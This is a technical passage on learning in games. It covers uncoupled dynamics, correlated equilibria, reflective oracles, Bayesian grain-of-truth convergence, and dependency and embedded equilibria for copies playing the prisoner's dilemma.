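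If we change Carol's payoffs slightly, so that she is indifferent when Alice shows heads 51 per cent of the time, then in the new equilibrium Alice shows heads 51 per cent of the time and the others half the time. A rule that leads to equilibrium must leave Alice at 51 per cent in this game. Her own payoffs have not changed and the rule does not depend on Carol's, so it must also leave her at 51 per cent in the original game when the others are at one half. If Alice alone moves away from one half, the rule does not bring her back. The same is true of Bob and Carol.

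The matrix that describes how small deviations grow or shrink has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues, which give the growth rates, therefore add up to zero. If deviations shrink in some directions, they must grow in others, so the equilibrium can't be stable in the way Hart and Mas-Colell require.

Under an uncoupled rule, each player uses their own payoffs and everybody's strategies. In Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, the strategies of rational players who have this information form an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude from this that reaching an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one.

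Players can still learn their way to equilibrium in several cases the theorem doesn't cover. In a zero-sum game, Alice can work out Bob's payoffs from her own, so a rule that uses only her own payoffs can still lead to equilibrium. The theorem is therefore consistent with the convergence proof for the damped iteration against a hostile environment. Rules that use randomness and memory can also succeed. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that if a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, players who experiment at random can be sure of reaching one while remembering only the last two rounds. However, such a rule is a kind of search, and although it is guaranteed to succeed eventually, it may take a long time.

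### What no-regret learning still delivers

Uncoupled rules can always reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a coordinator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after hearing their action, could gain by choosing a different one. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to ignore the coordinator before hearing anything. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two actions are drawn independently.

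Players can learn a correlated equilibrium without a coordinator if their learning rules reduce *swap regret*, a stronger measure than ordinary regret. Alice's swap regret is what she would have gained by showing tails every time she showed heads, and likewise for every other swap of one action for another. If each player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the frequencies of the players' joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, where no player can gain from such a swap. Learning rules with this guarantee exist for every finite game, and each player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow one.

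For matching pennies, this is as good as learning the Nash equilibrium. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities of heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails, with Alice's side first. Alice is willing to show heads when told to only if $a \geq b$, and tails only if $d \geq c$. Bob is willing to show heads only if $c \geq a$, and tails only if $b \geq d$. Together these give

$$a \geq b \geq d \geq c \geq a,$$

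so all four are equal to one quarter. Two such learners will therefore produce each pair of sides equally often in the long run.

In other games, learners can settle on a pattern that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If both give way, each earns 6. If only one gives way, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. If neither does, both earn nothing. Now suppose one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver gives way is picked at random, with equal probability, and each driver is told only their own move. If Alice is told to give way, Bob is equally likely to give way or drive on, so obeying earns her 4 on average and driving on earns 3.5. If she is told to drive on, she knows that Bob will give way, so obeying earns her 7 and giving way earns 6.

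Each driver earns 5 on average. In the mixed Nash equilibrium each earns about 4.67, and if they alternated between the two pure equilibria, each would earn 4.5. The game also has many other correlated equilibria, including all of its Nash equilibria. The guarantee implies only that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, so an analyst who knows that both drivers learn this way still can't tell which pattern they will follow, or whether they will settle on one.

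## Building agents that can predict each other without contradiction

Bayesian players can learn to play an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the other's real strategy. Such players are hard to write as programs, because two programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish. Fallenstein and colleagues proposed an idealised device, the reflective oracle, that removes this obstacle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, credits the idea to Taylor and Fallenstein, who built on earlier work by Christiano.

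### Agents inside a world program

Fallenstein and colleagues describe the whole world as one program that runs and returns an outcome. The agent is a piece of code inside that program. Any other agents are also pieces of code in it, and the program doesn't mark them as players.

In the simplest example, the world pays \$20 if the agent's code returns 0 and \$15 if it returns 1. The agent compares its actions using $W(a)$, the amount the world pays when the output of the agent's code is replaced by $a$. This is causal decision theory, the rule of judging an action by what it causes. $W(0)$ is \$20 and $W(1)$ is \$15, so the agent should return 0.

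If Bob is also in the world, Alice's $W(a)$ calls Bob's code and his version calls hers, so she can't compare $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ by running them. She needs another way to learn what a program is likely to return.

### What a reflective oracle answers

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a computation. Here, a query is a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ is a program and $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ can toss coins and consult the same oracle.

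Suppose first that $M$ always finishes and returns 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

- if $M$ returns 1 with probability above $p$, the oracle answers 1;
- if $M$ returns 1 with probability below $p$, the oracle answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

Each answer is drawn independently, even if a program repeats the same query.

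The third rule prevents contradictions. Take a program $M$ that asks whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

$$M = 1 - O(M, \tfrac12).$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $M$ returns 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x < 1/2$, $M$ would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time and $x$ would be 1, a contradiction. Likewise, if $x > 1/2$, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time and $x$ would be 0. So $x$ must be $1/2$. $M$ then returns 1 exactly half the time, so the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

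The oracle's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that the program returned 1 exactly 30 per cent of the time.

A program can estimate another program's probabilities to any precision by asking about one threshold after another. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that it can't determine them exactly, because the answer may be random when the threshold equals the probability.

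Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by extending the method of Nash's first proof that equilibria exist. They consider tables that list the oracle's answer to every query and the output probabilities of every program. A map takes each table to the tables consistent with it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, which gives a reflective oracle.

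### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function $u$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be a program that works out the outcome of each action and then returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

$E$ returns 1 with probability above one half if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below one half if action 0 does. To decide, the agent only asks the oracle about $(E, \frac12)$ and takes the action the oracle returns. In the earlier example, if \$20 has utility 1 and \$15 has utility 0.75, $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets \$20.

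The agent passes a description of $E$ to the oracle instead of running $E$, so the agent always finishes, and other programs can safely include it in their own models of the world. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

The main theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues is that when several such agents share a world, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. If one of Alice's two actions, 0 or 1, is strictly better for her given how the others play, a reflective oracle must answer with that action, and she takes it. If the two are equally good, she may take either or randomise. In each case she plays a best response. Conversely, an oracle that broke the rules on Alice's query would sometimes make her take the worse action, so the agents' strategies wouldn't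 be an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If Bob shows heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $q$ to Alice and tails is worth $1-q$. Her program $E_A$ therefore returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{q - (1-q) + 1}{2} = q,$$

so her query amounts to asking whether Bob is more likely to show heads than tails. The same calculation for Bob gives $1-p$, where $p$ is Alice's probability of showing heads, so his query asks whether she is more likely to show tails.

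If $q$ were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1 to Alice, so she would always show heads. It would then always answer 0 to Bob, so $q$ would be zero, a contradiction. If $q$ were below one half, Alice would always show tails and Bob would always show heads, so $q$ would be one, again a contradiction. So $q$ is one half, and the same reasoning shows that $p$ is too. All the randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle, since neither player's code tosses a coin to choose a side.

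The method also works when the bystander gives Alice two extra pennies if both players show heads. With her payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $E_A$ returns 1 with probability $0.25 + 0.75q$. This probability is one half when $q = 1/3$, so the oracle must answer 1 to Bob's query a third of the time.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the agents' code doesn't determine which one they play. The stag hunt is one such game. Hunting stag (action 1) is worthwhile only if the other player hunts stag with a probability of at least 3/4.

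One reflective oracle always answers 1 to both queries, so both players hunt stag. Another always answers 0, so both hunt hare. A third answers 1 to each query with probability 3/4, so each player hunts stag with that probability. Alice and Bob run the same code in all three cases. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that each Nash equilibrium of such a game is produced by some reflective oracle.

The theorem therefore explains how agents that treat each other as part of the environment can be in equilibrium, but not how they would come to agree on one. Reading both agents' source code would not reveal which oracle they were using. Payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points could be reasons to expect one oracle rather than another, but the agents themselves never consider them.

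### A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

These agents know each other's code and play once. Leike and colleagues extended the approach to agents that interact forever and have to learn what the others are doing. Wyeth and colleagues later revised and completed it.

The class contains every strategy that a program can follow with access to coin tosses and one fixed reflective oracle. The program reads the history so far and returns the next action. After some histories it may run forever, and the oracle then assigns the leftover probability to the possible actions. If a program returns heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes, the oracle assigns heads a definite probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Every program therefore yields a complete strategy, and the whole class can be put in a numbered list.

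The class includes all strategies that an ordinary program can follow, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, as well as best responses to them. Because later payoffs count for less, a program can estimate the value of an action as precisely as needed by looking far enough ahead. But if two actions are exactly tied, a program that keeps refining its estimates until they differ will never stop. An oracle query settles the choice immediately, and either answer is fine if there is a tie.

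To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must also contain best responses to uncertain beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues build these beliefs from a mixture. Give each strategy $\pi$ in the class a positive weight $w_\pi$, with weights that sum to one, and let

$$\zeta = \sum_\pi w_\pi\, \pi.$$

For any sequence of actions, $\zeta$ gives at least $w_\pi$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. The mixture is said to *dominate* the class. (This has nothing to do with dominant strategies in game theory, which are best whatever the other side does.)

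If the weights halve with each extra bit of program length, and the shortest program for Bob's strategy has 20 bits, his strategy has a weight of about one in a million. As in Kalai and Lehrer's argument, this weight limits how badly $\zeta$ can predict his moves.

The difficulty is to keep $\zeta$ inside the class it dominates. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why the usual approaches fail. No program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by using a wider class, whose members may leave some probability unassigned. That class has a member that dominates it, but in general no program can compute this member's next-step predictions to a chosen precision. Adding an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because it also makes more predictors computable, and the best predictor for this larger class can't be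 computed even with the oracle.

With a reflective oracle, the mixture belongs to the class. This holds even if the weights sum to less than one and can only be approximated from below, as in Solomonoff's theory. In that case, the program for the mixture needs the probability that its own completed version gives to the history so far, which it gets by querying the oracle about itself.

### Bayesian players in a known game

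Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game repeatedly, each sees the other's actions, and each uses $\zeta$ as a belief about the other. Alice's best response to $\zeta$ is in the class, so Bob's $\zeta$ gives it positive weight. Likewise, Alice's $\zeta$ gives positive weight to Bob's best response. Both beliefs contain a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and play eventually comes close to that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

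In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round each end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. Some deterministic strategy is always at least as good as any other strategy, but it may not be in the class.

The 2016 paper stated that Bayesian players would converge, but Wyeth and colleagues say it neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the proof needs. It also required each player to know that the others were Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

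Convergence takes time, and an equilibrium may be a poor guide until then. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a player in rock-paper-scissors whose opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games. A sensible Bayesian would start with paper instead of choosing evenly among the three.

### How this avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar's three properties (learnability, consistency and diversity) can't all hold at once. The new class is learnable and consistent but only partly diverse. It is closed under relabelling actions, but some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic variation in the class.

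One such strategy works through the numbered list of programs. In round $t$, it queries the oracle about whether program $t$ is more likely to show heads than tails after the history so far, and does the opposite. If program 50 is a deterministic strategy in the class, the new strategy is certain to show the other side in round 50, so program 50 takes an action that has probability zero under the new strategy. The same argument applies to every deterministic strategy in the class, so none of them is a variation of the new strategy. The new strategy is also on the list. In the round that matches its own number, it is in the same position as the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so it shows each side with probability one half.

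Nachbar's proof also relied on each deterministic strategy having an "evil twin" that always beats it. The twins are still in this class, but the players' best responses can randomise, so a twin can't predict every move.

Foster and Young's theorem concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas the new results assume payoffs that a program can compute. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so a draw from a continuous range almost never produces one.

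This restricts the games that the results cover, but Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument would fail here anyway. The argument relies on Bob's forecast almost never making him exactly indifferent between his two actions. Here, his forecast comes from a mixture that includes programs that do not always finish, and the oracle can fill the gaps they leave so that both actions have exactly the same value.

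Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only smooth, deterministic rules that adjust the players' current strategies. The players here respond to the whole history and can randomise.

### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Neither player knows the payoffs, or even that there is another player. Alice repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads, so she wins two thirds of the rounds.

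Both could do better. Alice would win every round by always showing heads, and Bob would win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. But each starts with a *dogmatic* prior, under which an agent that departs from the present pattern will very likely never receive any reward again. Since the pattern keeps yielding some reward, neither ever tests that belief. Their priors assign the truth a positive probability, but the agents never reach an equilibrium.

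Thompson sampling, which an earlier agent used on slot machines of unknown attitude, avoids this trap. Here, the player draws a whole environment and follows the best strategy for it for a period before drawing again. Each period lasts until the payoffs beyond it make up only a small share of the discounted total. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, that share falls below a half after 7 rounds and below one per cent after 44. The permitted share shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so the periods get longer.

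However dogmatic Bob's prior is, he will eventually sample an environment in which departing from the pattern is safe. He then tries it and finds that nothing terrible happens. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over a class of environments built with the same oracle, the probability that each is playing within epsilon of a best response tends to one. The result holds for any computable game, including one long game that never repeats.

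The result has two limitations. First, the players generally don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may be bad responses to those moves. Second, a "best response" is only the best that a player can still do from the present position. In the earlier example, a Bayesian Alice never opens the door because she gives it a 10 per cent chance of being a trap. With Thompson sampling, she opens it in the first period with probability 0.9. If it is a trap, she gets nothing from then on, but she still counts as playing optimally because no strategy could then earn her anything.

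### Computable only in the limit

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist without giving a way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that constructs one in the limit. It puts all possible queries in a list and works in stages:

1. At stage $k$, it considers ways of answering the first $k$ queries, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. At stage 10, for example, it has ten queries and probabilities in steps of 1/1024.
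2. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, using the proposed answers, and rejects any proposal that already breaks the oracle's rules.
3. It extends a surviving proposal to stage $k+1$, keeping the earlier answers almost the same. If no extension works, it goes back and tries a different proposal.

Each stage has finitely many proposals, so the procedure can revise its answer at any stage only finitely many times. The answers eventually settle, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

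A quantity is *limit-computable* if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. This is weaker than being computable to a chosen precision, because the program doesn't have to indicate how close its current guess is. Here, a proposal may look consistent for a billion steps and then fail when one of the programs returns an answer.

A cleverer procedure could not provide a general stopping rule either. Suppose a program could work out how long to run the procedure to get each of the oracle's probabilities to within a third. Someone could then write a second program that estimates, without calling the oracle, how likely the oracle is to answer 1 about this second program at the threshold of one half. The second program returns 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. It tosses no coins, so its output is certain, and so is the oracle's answer about it. An estimate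 to within a third is enough to identify that answer, and the program returns the opposite. The oracle's answer would then be wrong, which is a contradiction, so no such stopping rule exists.

The strategies built from the oracle have the same limitation. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they hope that approximations to it can lead to practical methods. A player who stops the procedure after an hour gets a strategy, but no guarantee of how close it is to the intended one.

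The oracle's answers are easier to find for a single game. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if a finite set of programs query the oracle only about one another, and make a limited number of queries, solving for a Nash equilibrium of a larger finite game gives suitable answers. For matching pennies, any standard algorithm can find this equilibrium. But the method computes an equilibrium to build the oracle, so it doesn't explain how agents without an oracle would find an equilibrium.

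### Do all players share one oracle?

Every result about mutual prediction in this framework assumes that the players consult the same oracle. The players can still have different beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the approach to agents that also predict themselves, notes that one oracle can serve agents with different priors. But the shared oracle coordinates the players in ways that their own reasoning doesn't.

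If a one-shot game has only one equilibrium, sharing an oracle makes no difference. In matching pennies, any two reflective oracles would have Alice and Bob each play heads with probability 1/2. In the stag hunt, however, Alice's oracle might select the stag equilibrium while Bob's selects the hare equilibrium. Alice would then hunt stag alone and catch nothing, even though each player made a best response to what their own oracle implied about the other.

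In a long game, Bob's strategy might not be in Alice's class. Wyeth and colleagues note that every strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle works for all of them. If Bob's strategy is computable with his oracle but not with Alice's, her prior may give it no probability, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Giving each player a separate oracle and letting the oracles answer questions about each other doesn't remove the assumption, because their answers would still have to be consistent.

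Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and write that it is hard to see how it can be justified. People have to stop reasoning about each other at some point, and a reflective oracle is one model of how that happens, but the model gives no reason why two strangers would stop in compatible ways. The paper suggests, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when one agent uses the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

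The assumption also matters less when the other side is simpler. Whichever oracle Alice uses, the class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, so she can learn to predict a Bob who has no oracle.

Some guarantees hold even against opponents outside the class. Kusum studies a dominant predictor for sequences of zeros and ones, which could stand for Bob's moves. Suppose Bob repeats his previous move in every even-numbered round and chooses his odd-numbered moves in a way that no program can reproduce. The predictor still learns to predict his even-numbered moves with near certainty, whereas Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern.

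Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. In the rounds where it forecasts heads with a probability of around 70 per cent, heads will come up about 70 per cent of the time. Alice could still lose badly with calibrated forecasts. If Bob can tell whether her forecast is slightly above or below one half, he can always show the side she thinks less likely. Her forecasts will settle near one half, where they are well calibrated, but he will win every round.

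## Checking whether the two choices are independent

The definition of Nash equilibrium treats simultaneous choices as independent. In matching pennies, both players show heads with probability $pq$, so learning Alice's choice gives no information about Bob's. *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) treats this assumption as central to the definition. The assumption also holds for players who consult a shared reflective oracle, because the oracle draws each answer separately. It is doubtful if the players are copies of each other.

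### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Alice and Bob are two copies of one deterministic program. They play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, and each knows the other is an exact copy.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns one more by defecting. The same is true of Bob, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if Alice and Bob are copies in the same situation, they will do the same thing, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can happen. Both players prefer mutual cooperation.

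Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, so under causal decision theory she uses the same probability $r$ that he cooperates for both actions. Cooperating is then worth $2r$ and defecting is worth $3r + (1-r) = 1 + 2r$, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of $r$.

In *evidential decision theory*, an agent evaluates an action by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Let $s$ be the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice does, and $t$ the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Her expected payoff is now $2s$ from cooperating and $1 + 2t$ from defecting, so she should cooperate if $s - t$ is above one half. With an exact copy, $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, so she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. With an imperfect copy that matches her choice with probability $c$, whichever choice she makes, she should cooperate if $c$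 is above 3/4.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that choices depend on each other. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95 per cent of the time will make the same choice in about 90 per cent of games. Each is equally likely to cooperate whatever the other does, so $s$ and $t$ are both 0.95, and evidential decision theory also recommends defecting.

As in Newcomb's problem, the two theories disagree only about what to do once the game has begun. A designer who writes the program before it is copied controls both players' choices, so even on the causal view, they should write one that cooperates with its copy.

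### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed a solution concept for players whose choices may depend on each other. It starts from a joint distribution $p(a,b)$ over pairs of actions, which can contain any correlation. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that Alice might take has the highest conditional expected payoff,

$$\sum_b p(b \mid a)\,u_A(a,b) \;\geq\; \sum_b p(b \mid a')\,u_A(a',b) \quad \text{for every } a',$$

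and the same holds for Bob.

A correlated equilibrium also allows correlation, but its condition has $p(b \mid a)$ on both sides of the inequality, because Alice assumes that ignoring the coordinator wouldn't change what Bob does. In the prisoner's dilemma, she always gains by switching to defection, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, her expectations about Bob change with her action.

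Both players can be willing to use both actions only if $s - t$ is exactly one half. Spohn finds two families of such equilibria. In one, each player cooperates with probability $x$, and the four outcomes have the probabilities

$$p(C,C) = \tfrac{x(1+x)}{2}, \qquad p(C,D) = p(D,C) = \tfrac{x(1-x)}{2}, \qquad p(D,D) = \tfrac{(1-x)(2-x)}{2}.$$

Bob then cooperates with probability $(1+x)/2$ if Alice does and $x/2$ if she doesn't, and she earns $1+x$ on average from either action. Both players always defect at $x = 0$ and always cooperate at $x = 1$. At $x = 1/2$ they make the same choice in three quarters of games and earn 1.5 each on average. The other family mostly favours one player. At one end, the outcome where Alice cooperates and Bob defects never occurs, and the other three outcomes are equally likely. Alice then earns 2 on average and Bob earns 1.

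At $x = 1$ nobody ever defects, so the probability of Bob's action given that Alice defects is undefined. Spohn solves this by approaching the equilibrium through a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, and taking the limit of the conditional payoffs.

This makes it easy to qualify as an equilibrium. Spohn proves that any pair of actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Suppose they play the pair with probability $1 - 1/n$ and the Nash equilibrium otherwise. A player who finds herself taking some other action can infer that they are playing the Nash equilibrium, where no action earns more than her equilibrium payoff. She therefore has no reason to prefer that action. (The full proof adds a small adjustment for actions that the Nash equilibrium never uses.)

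Dependence can also hurt a player. In one dependency equilibrium of matching pennies, the pennies always match, with heads and tails equally likely, so Bob loses every round. Whichever side he shows, he expects Alice to show the same one, so neither action looks better. He would lose only half the time if he could make his choice independent of hers, but the definition doesn't include that option.

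A game usually has many dependency equilibria. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) builds on a result which implies that, for a typical game in which each player has $m$ actions, the solutions of the equilibrium equations form a set with $(m-1)^2$ dimensions. The set is a curve for two actions and has 81 dimensions for ten. The Nash equilibria of such a game are isolated points. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a concept between the two, which allows some dependencies between players and rules out others. Without such a restriction, or independent evidence about how the players are linked, dependency equilibrium predicts very little.

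Spohn admits that the idea looks like "causal nonsense", because Alice's choice seems to depend on Bob's while his depends on hers. He replies that a correlation can come from a common cause, so the players need to believe only that something has shaped both of their decisions, not that their actions influence each other. Spohn looks for this common cause in the players' earlier interactions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which extends dependency equilibria to games with private information, looks for it in the similarity of their decision procedures, so the players need not have met.

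Other writers had argued for cooperation more directly, by assuming that players in the same situation act alike. In Douglas Hofstadter's well-known version, "superrationality", the players choose the best of the outcomes in which they act alike. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but points out that mutual defection also satisfies the assumption. The argument is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ, whereas dependency equilibrium doesn't require symmetry.

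### Agents that predict their own actions

Spohn doesn't explain how players would learn the joint distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, gives an account based on Bayesian learning.

An ordinary Bayesian player has beliefs about its environment and updates them when it observes something. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about whole universes. Each universe specifies the agent's own strategy and the behaviour of everything else, including other players. The agent therefore predicts its own actions and updates its beliefs after acting as well as after observing.

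To evaluate an action, the agent updates its beliefs as if it had just seen itself take that action, then uses the new beliefs to predict what the other players are doing. These predictions can depend on the action because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and its own action is evidence about that. This can happen even if no universe contains a causal link between simultaneous moves. An agent that followed causal decision theory would skip this update and learn only from its observations.

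Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons why an agent's strategy might carry information about others. AI systems may be instances of the same base model, and separately built agents may arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. They measure the similarity an agent expects by the mutual information between its own strategy and its environment under its prior. If this is zero, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian player.

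They chose the evidential rule partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily predict the effects of interventions. The second reason makes the rule convenient to implement but doesn't show that it's correct.

A *subjective embedded equilibrium* consists of a strategy and a predictive model for each player, with two conditions:

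- Each strategy is a best response to the player's own model, using the conditional predictions just described.
- Each model gives the right probabilities for everything that can happen when the players follow their strategies.

In the epsilon version, the predictions only have to be within epsilon of the truth. The definition reduces to an ordinary subjective Nash equilibrium if every player believes that the others' current actions are independent of its own.

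The models can still differ on what would happen if a player did something it never does. An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by having all players share a distribution $q$ over the universes that the situation allows. Players use the true probabilities to evaluate actions they sometimes take, and $q$ to evaluate actions they never take. For twins, $q$ could assign probability only to universes in which both run the same program, so if Alice defected, Bob would too. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ instead keeps Bob's strategy fixed when Alice deviates, the embedded equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium can produce.

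Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They assume that each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the real universe, including the agent itself, and never rules out any history or action. Under these assumptions, agents in a repeated game with visible actions eventually play an epsilon-subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same prior, their play also comes close to that of an epsilon-embedded equilibrium. Reflective oracles provide one way to build a large class of universes that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

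### When two copies start to cooperate

In the example that Meulemans and colleagues return to several times, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of being rewarded later. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same strategy as itself, and $1-\alpha$ to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic strategies. (This $\alpha$ is a prior probability, not the inverse temperature.)

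Because the agents are identical and break ties in the same way, they always make the same choice. Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let $m$ be the probability that a strategy drawn from the pool would have done this. If the other is a copy, a single draw explains both players' behaviour, and this has probability $\alpha m$. Otherwise it takes two draws, and the probability is $(1-\alpha)m^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other is a copy is

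$$c = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m + (1-\alpha)m^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}.$$

With a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. With an independent player, cooperating earns exactly 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore $c - (1-c) = 2c - 1$, and the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Substituting the formula for $c$ gives the condition

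$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

Suppose a tenth of the pool consists of strategies that never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remaining strategies drop out with each round of mutual defection. An agent with $\alpha = 0.2$ then reasons as follows:

| Rounds of defection so far | $m$ | $\alpha$ must exceed | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Defect |
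| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

Both agents start cooperating in the fourth round and never stop, because further identical choices can't make a copy less likely. But $m$ never falls below 0.1 while they defect, so agents with $\alpha$ below about 0.09 defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria in the long run, and which one the agents reach depends only on the prior.

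The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In the version of the game used earlier for grim-trigger strategies, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Cooperating with a copy now gains 2 instead of 1, while cooperating with an independent player still loses 1. The threshold becomes $m/(2+m)$, and the agents in the table would start cooperating a round earlier.

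Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. A prior that allows for copies can also speed up learning. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the agents' actual strategy makes up a thousandth of the pool, the total error in predicting both players is at most about 12 bits, compared with 20 bits for an agent that treats the two strategies as unrelated. Both figures are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. An analyst who knows where two programs came from has better evidence about whether they are copies than the length of their descriptions.

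### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept every probability in the table and still recommend defecting. Alice's choice to cooperate is evidence that Bob is cooperating too, but it doesn't cause him to. On this view, she gives up a payoff of 1 for evidence about something she can't affect.

The usual response is that two causal reasoners get 1 each, while two evidential reasoners get 2 each. The causal theorist can agree that it is better to be one of a pair of cooperators, and still point out that Alice can no longer choose what kind of program she and Bob are. Spohn tries to avoid the dispute with a theory in which agents also represent the causes of their own decisions. He argues that in this theory even a causal reasoner could cooperate, but his 2007 paper only outlines the argument.

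Cooperation between copies doesn't show which decision theory they follow. Meulemans and colleagues describe ordinary Bayesian agents that follow causal decision theory and don't know the rules of the game. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its current action. These agents start cooperating at the same threshold, $m/(1+m)$, because they think cooperating will make the other player cooperate. This belief is false, but the two players always make the same choice, so nothing they see contradicts it. In general, when players have to learn the rules as well as the other players' behaviour, subjective Nash equilibrium and subjective embedded equilibrium allow exactly the same play.

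To predict what two copies will do, an analyst needs to know how they evaluate their options as well as how similar they are. If they reason causally and understand the game, they will both defect.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

Once the two agents have settled on cooperating, neither defects again. Cooperating earns Alice 2 per round, and she expects $1 + 2t$ from defecting, where $t$ is the probability that Bob would cooperate while she defected. Cooperating is therefore a best response only if she thinks $t$ is at most one half. A record of unbroken cooperation contains no direct evidence about $t$. Alice could get that evidence by defecting, but she would defect only if she already believed that Bob was likely to cooperate anyway.

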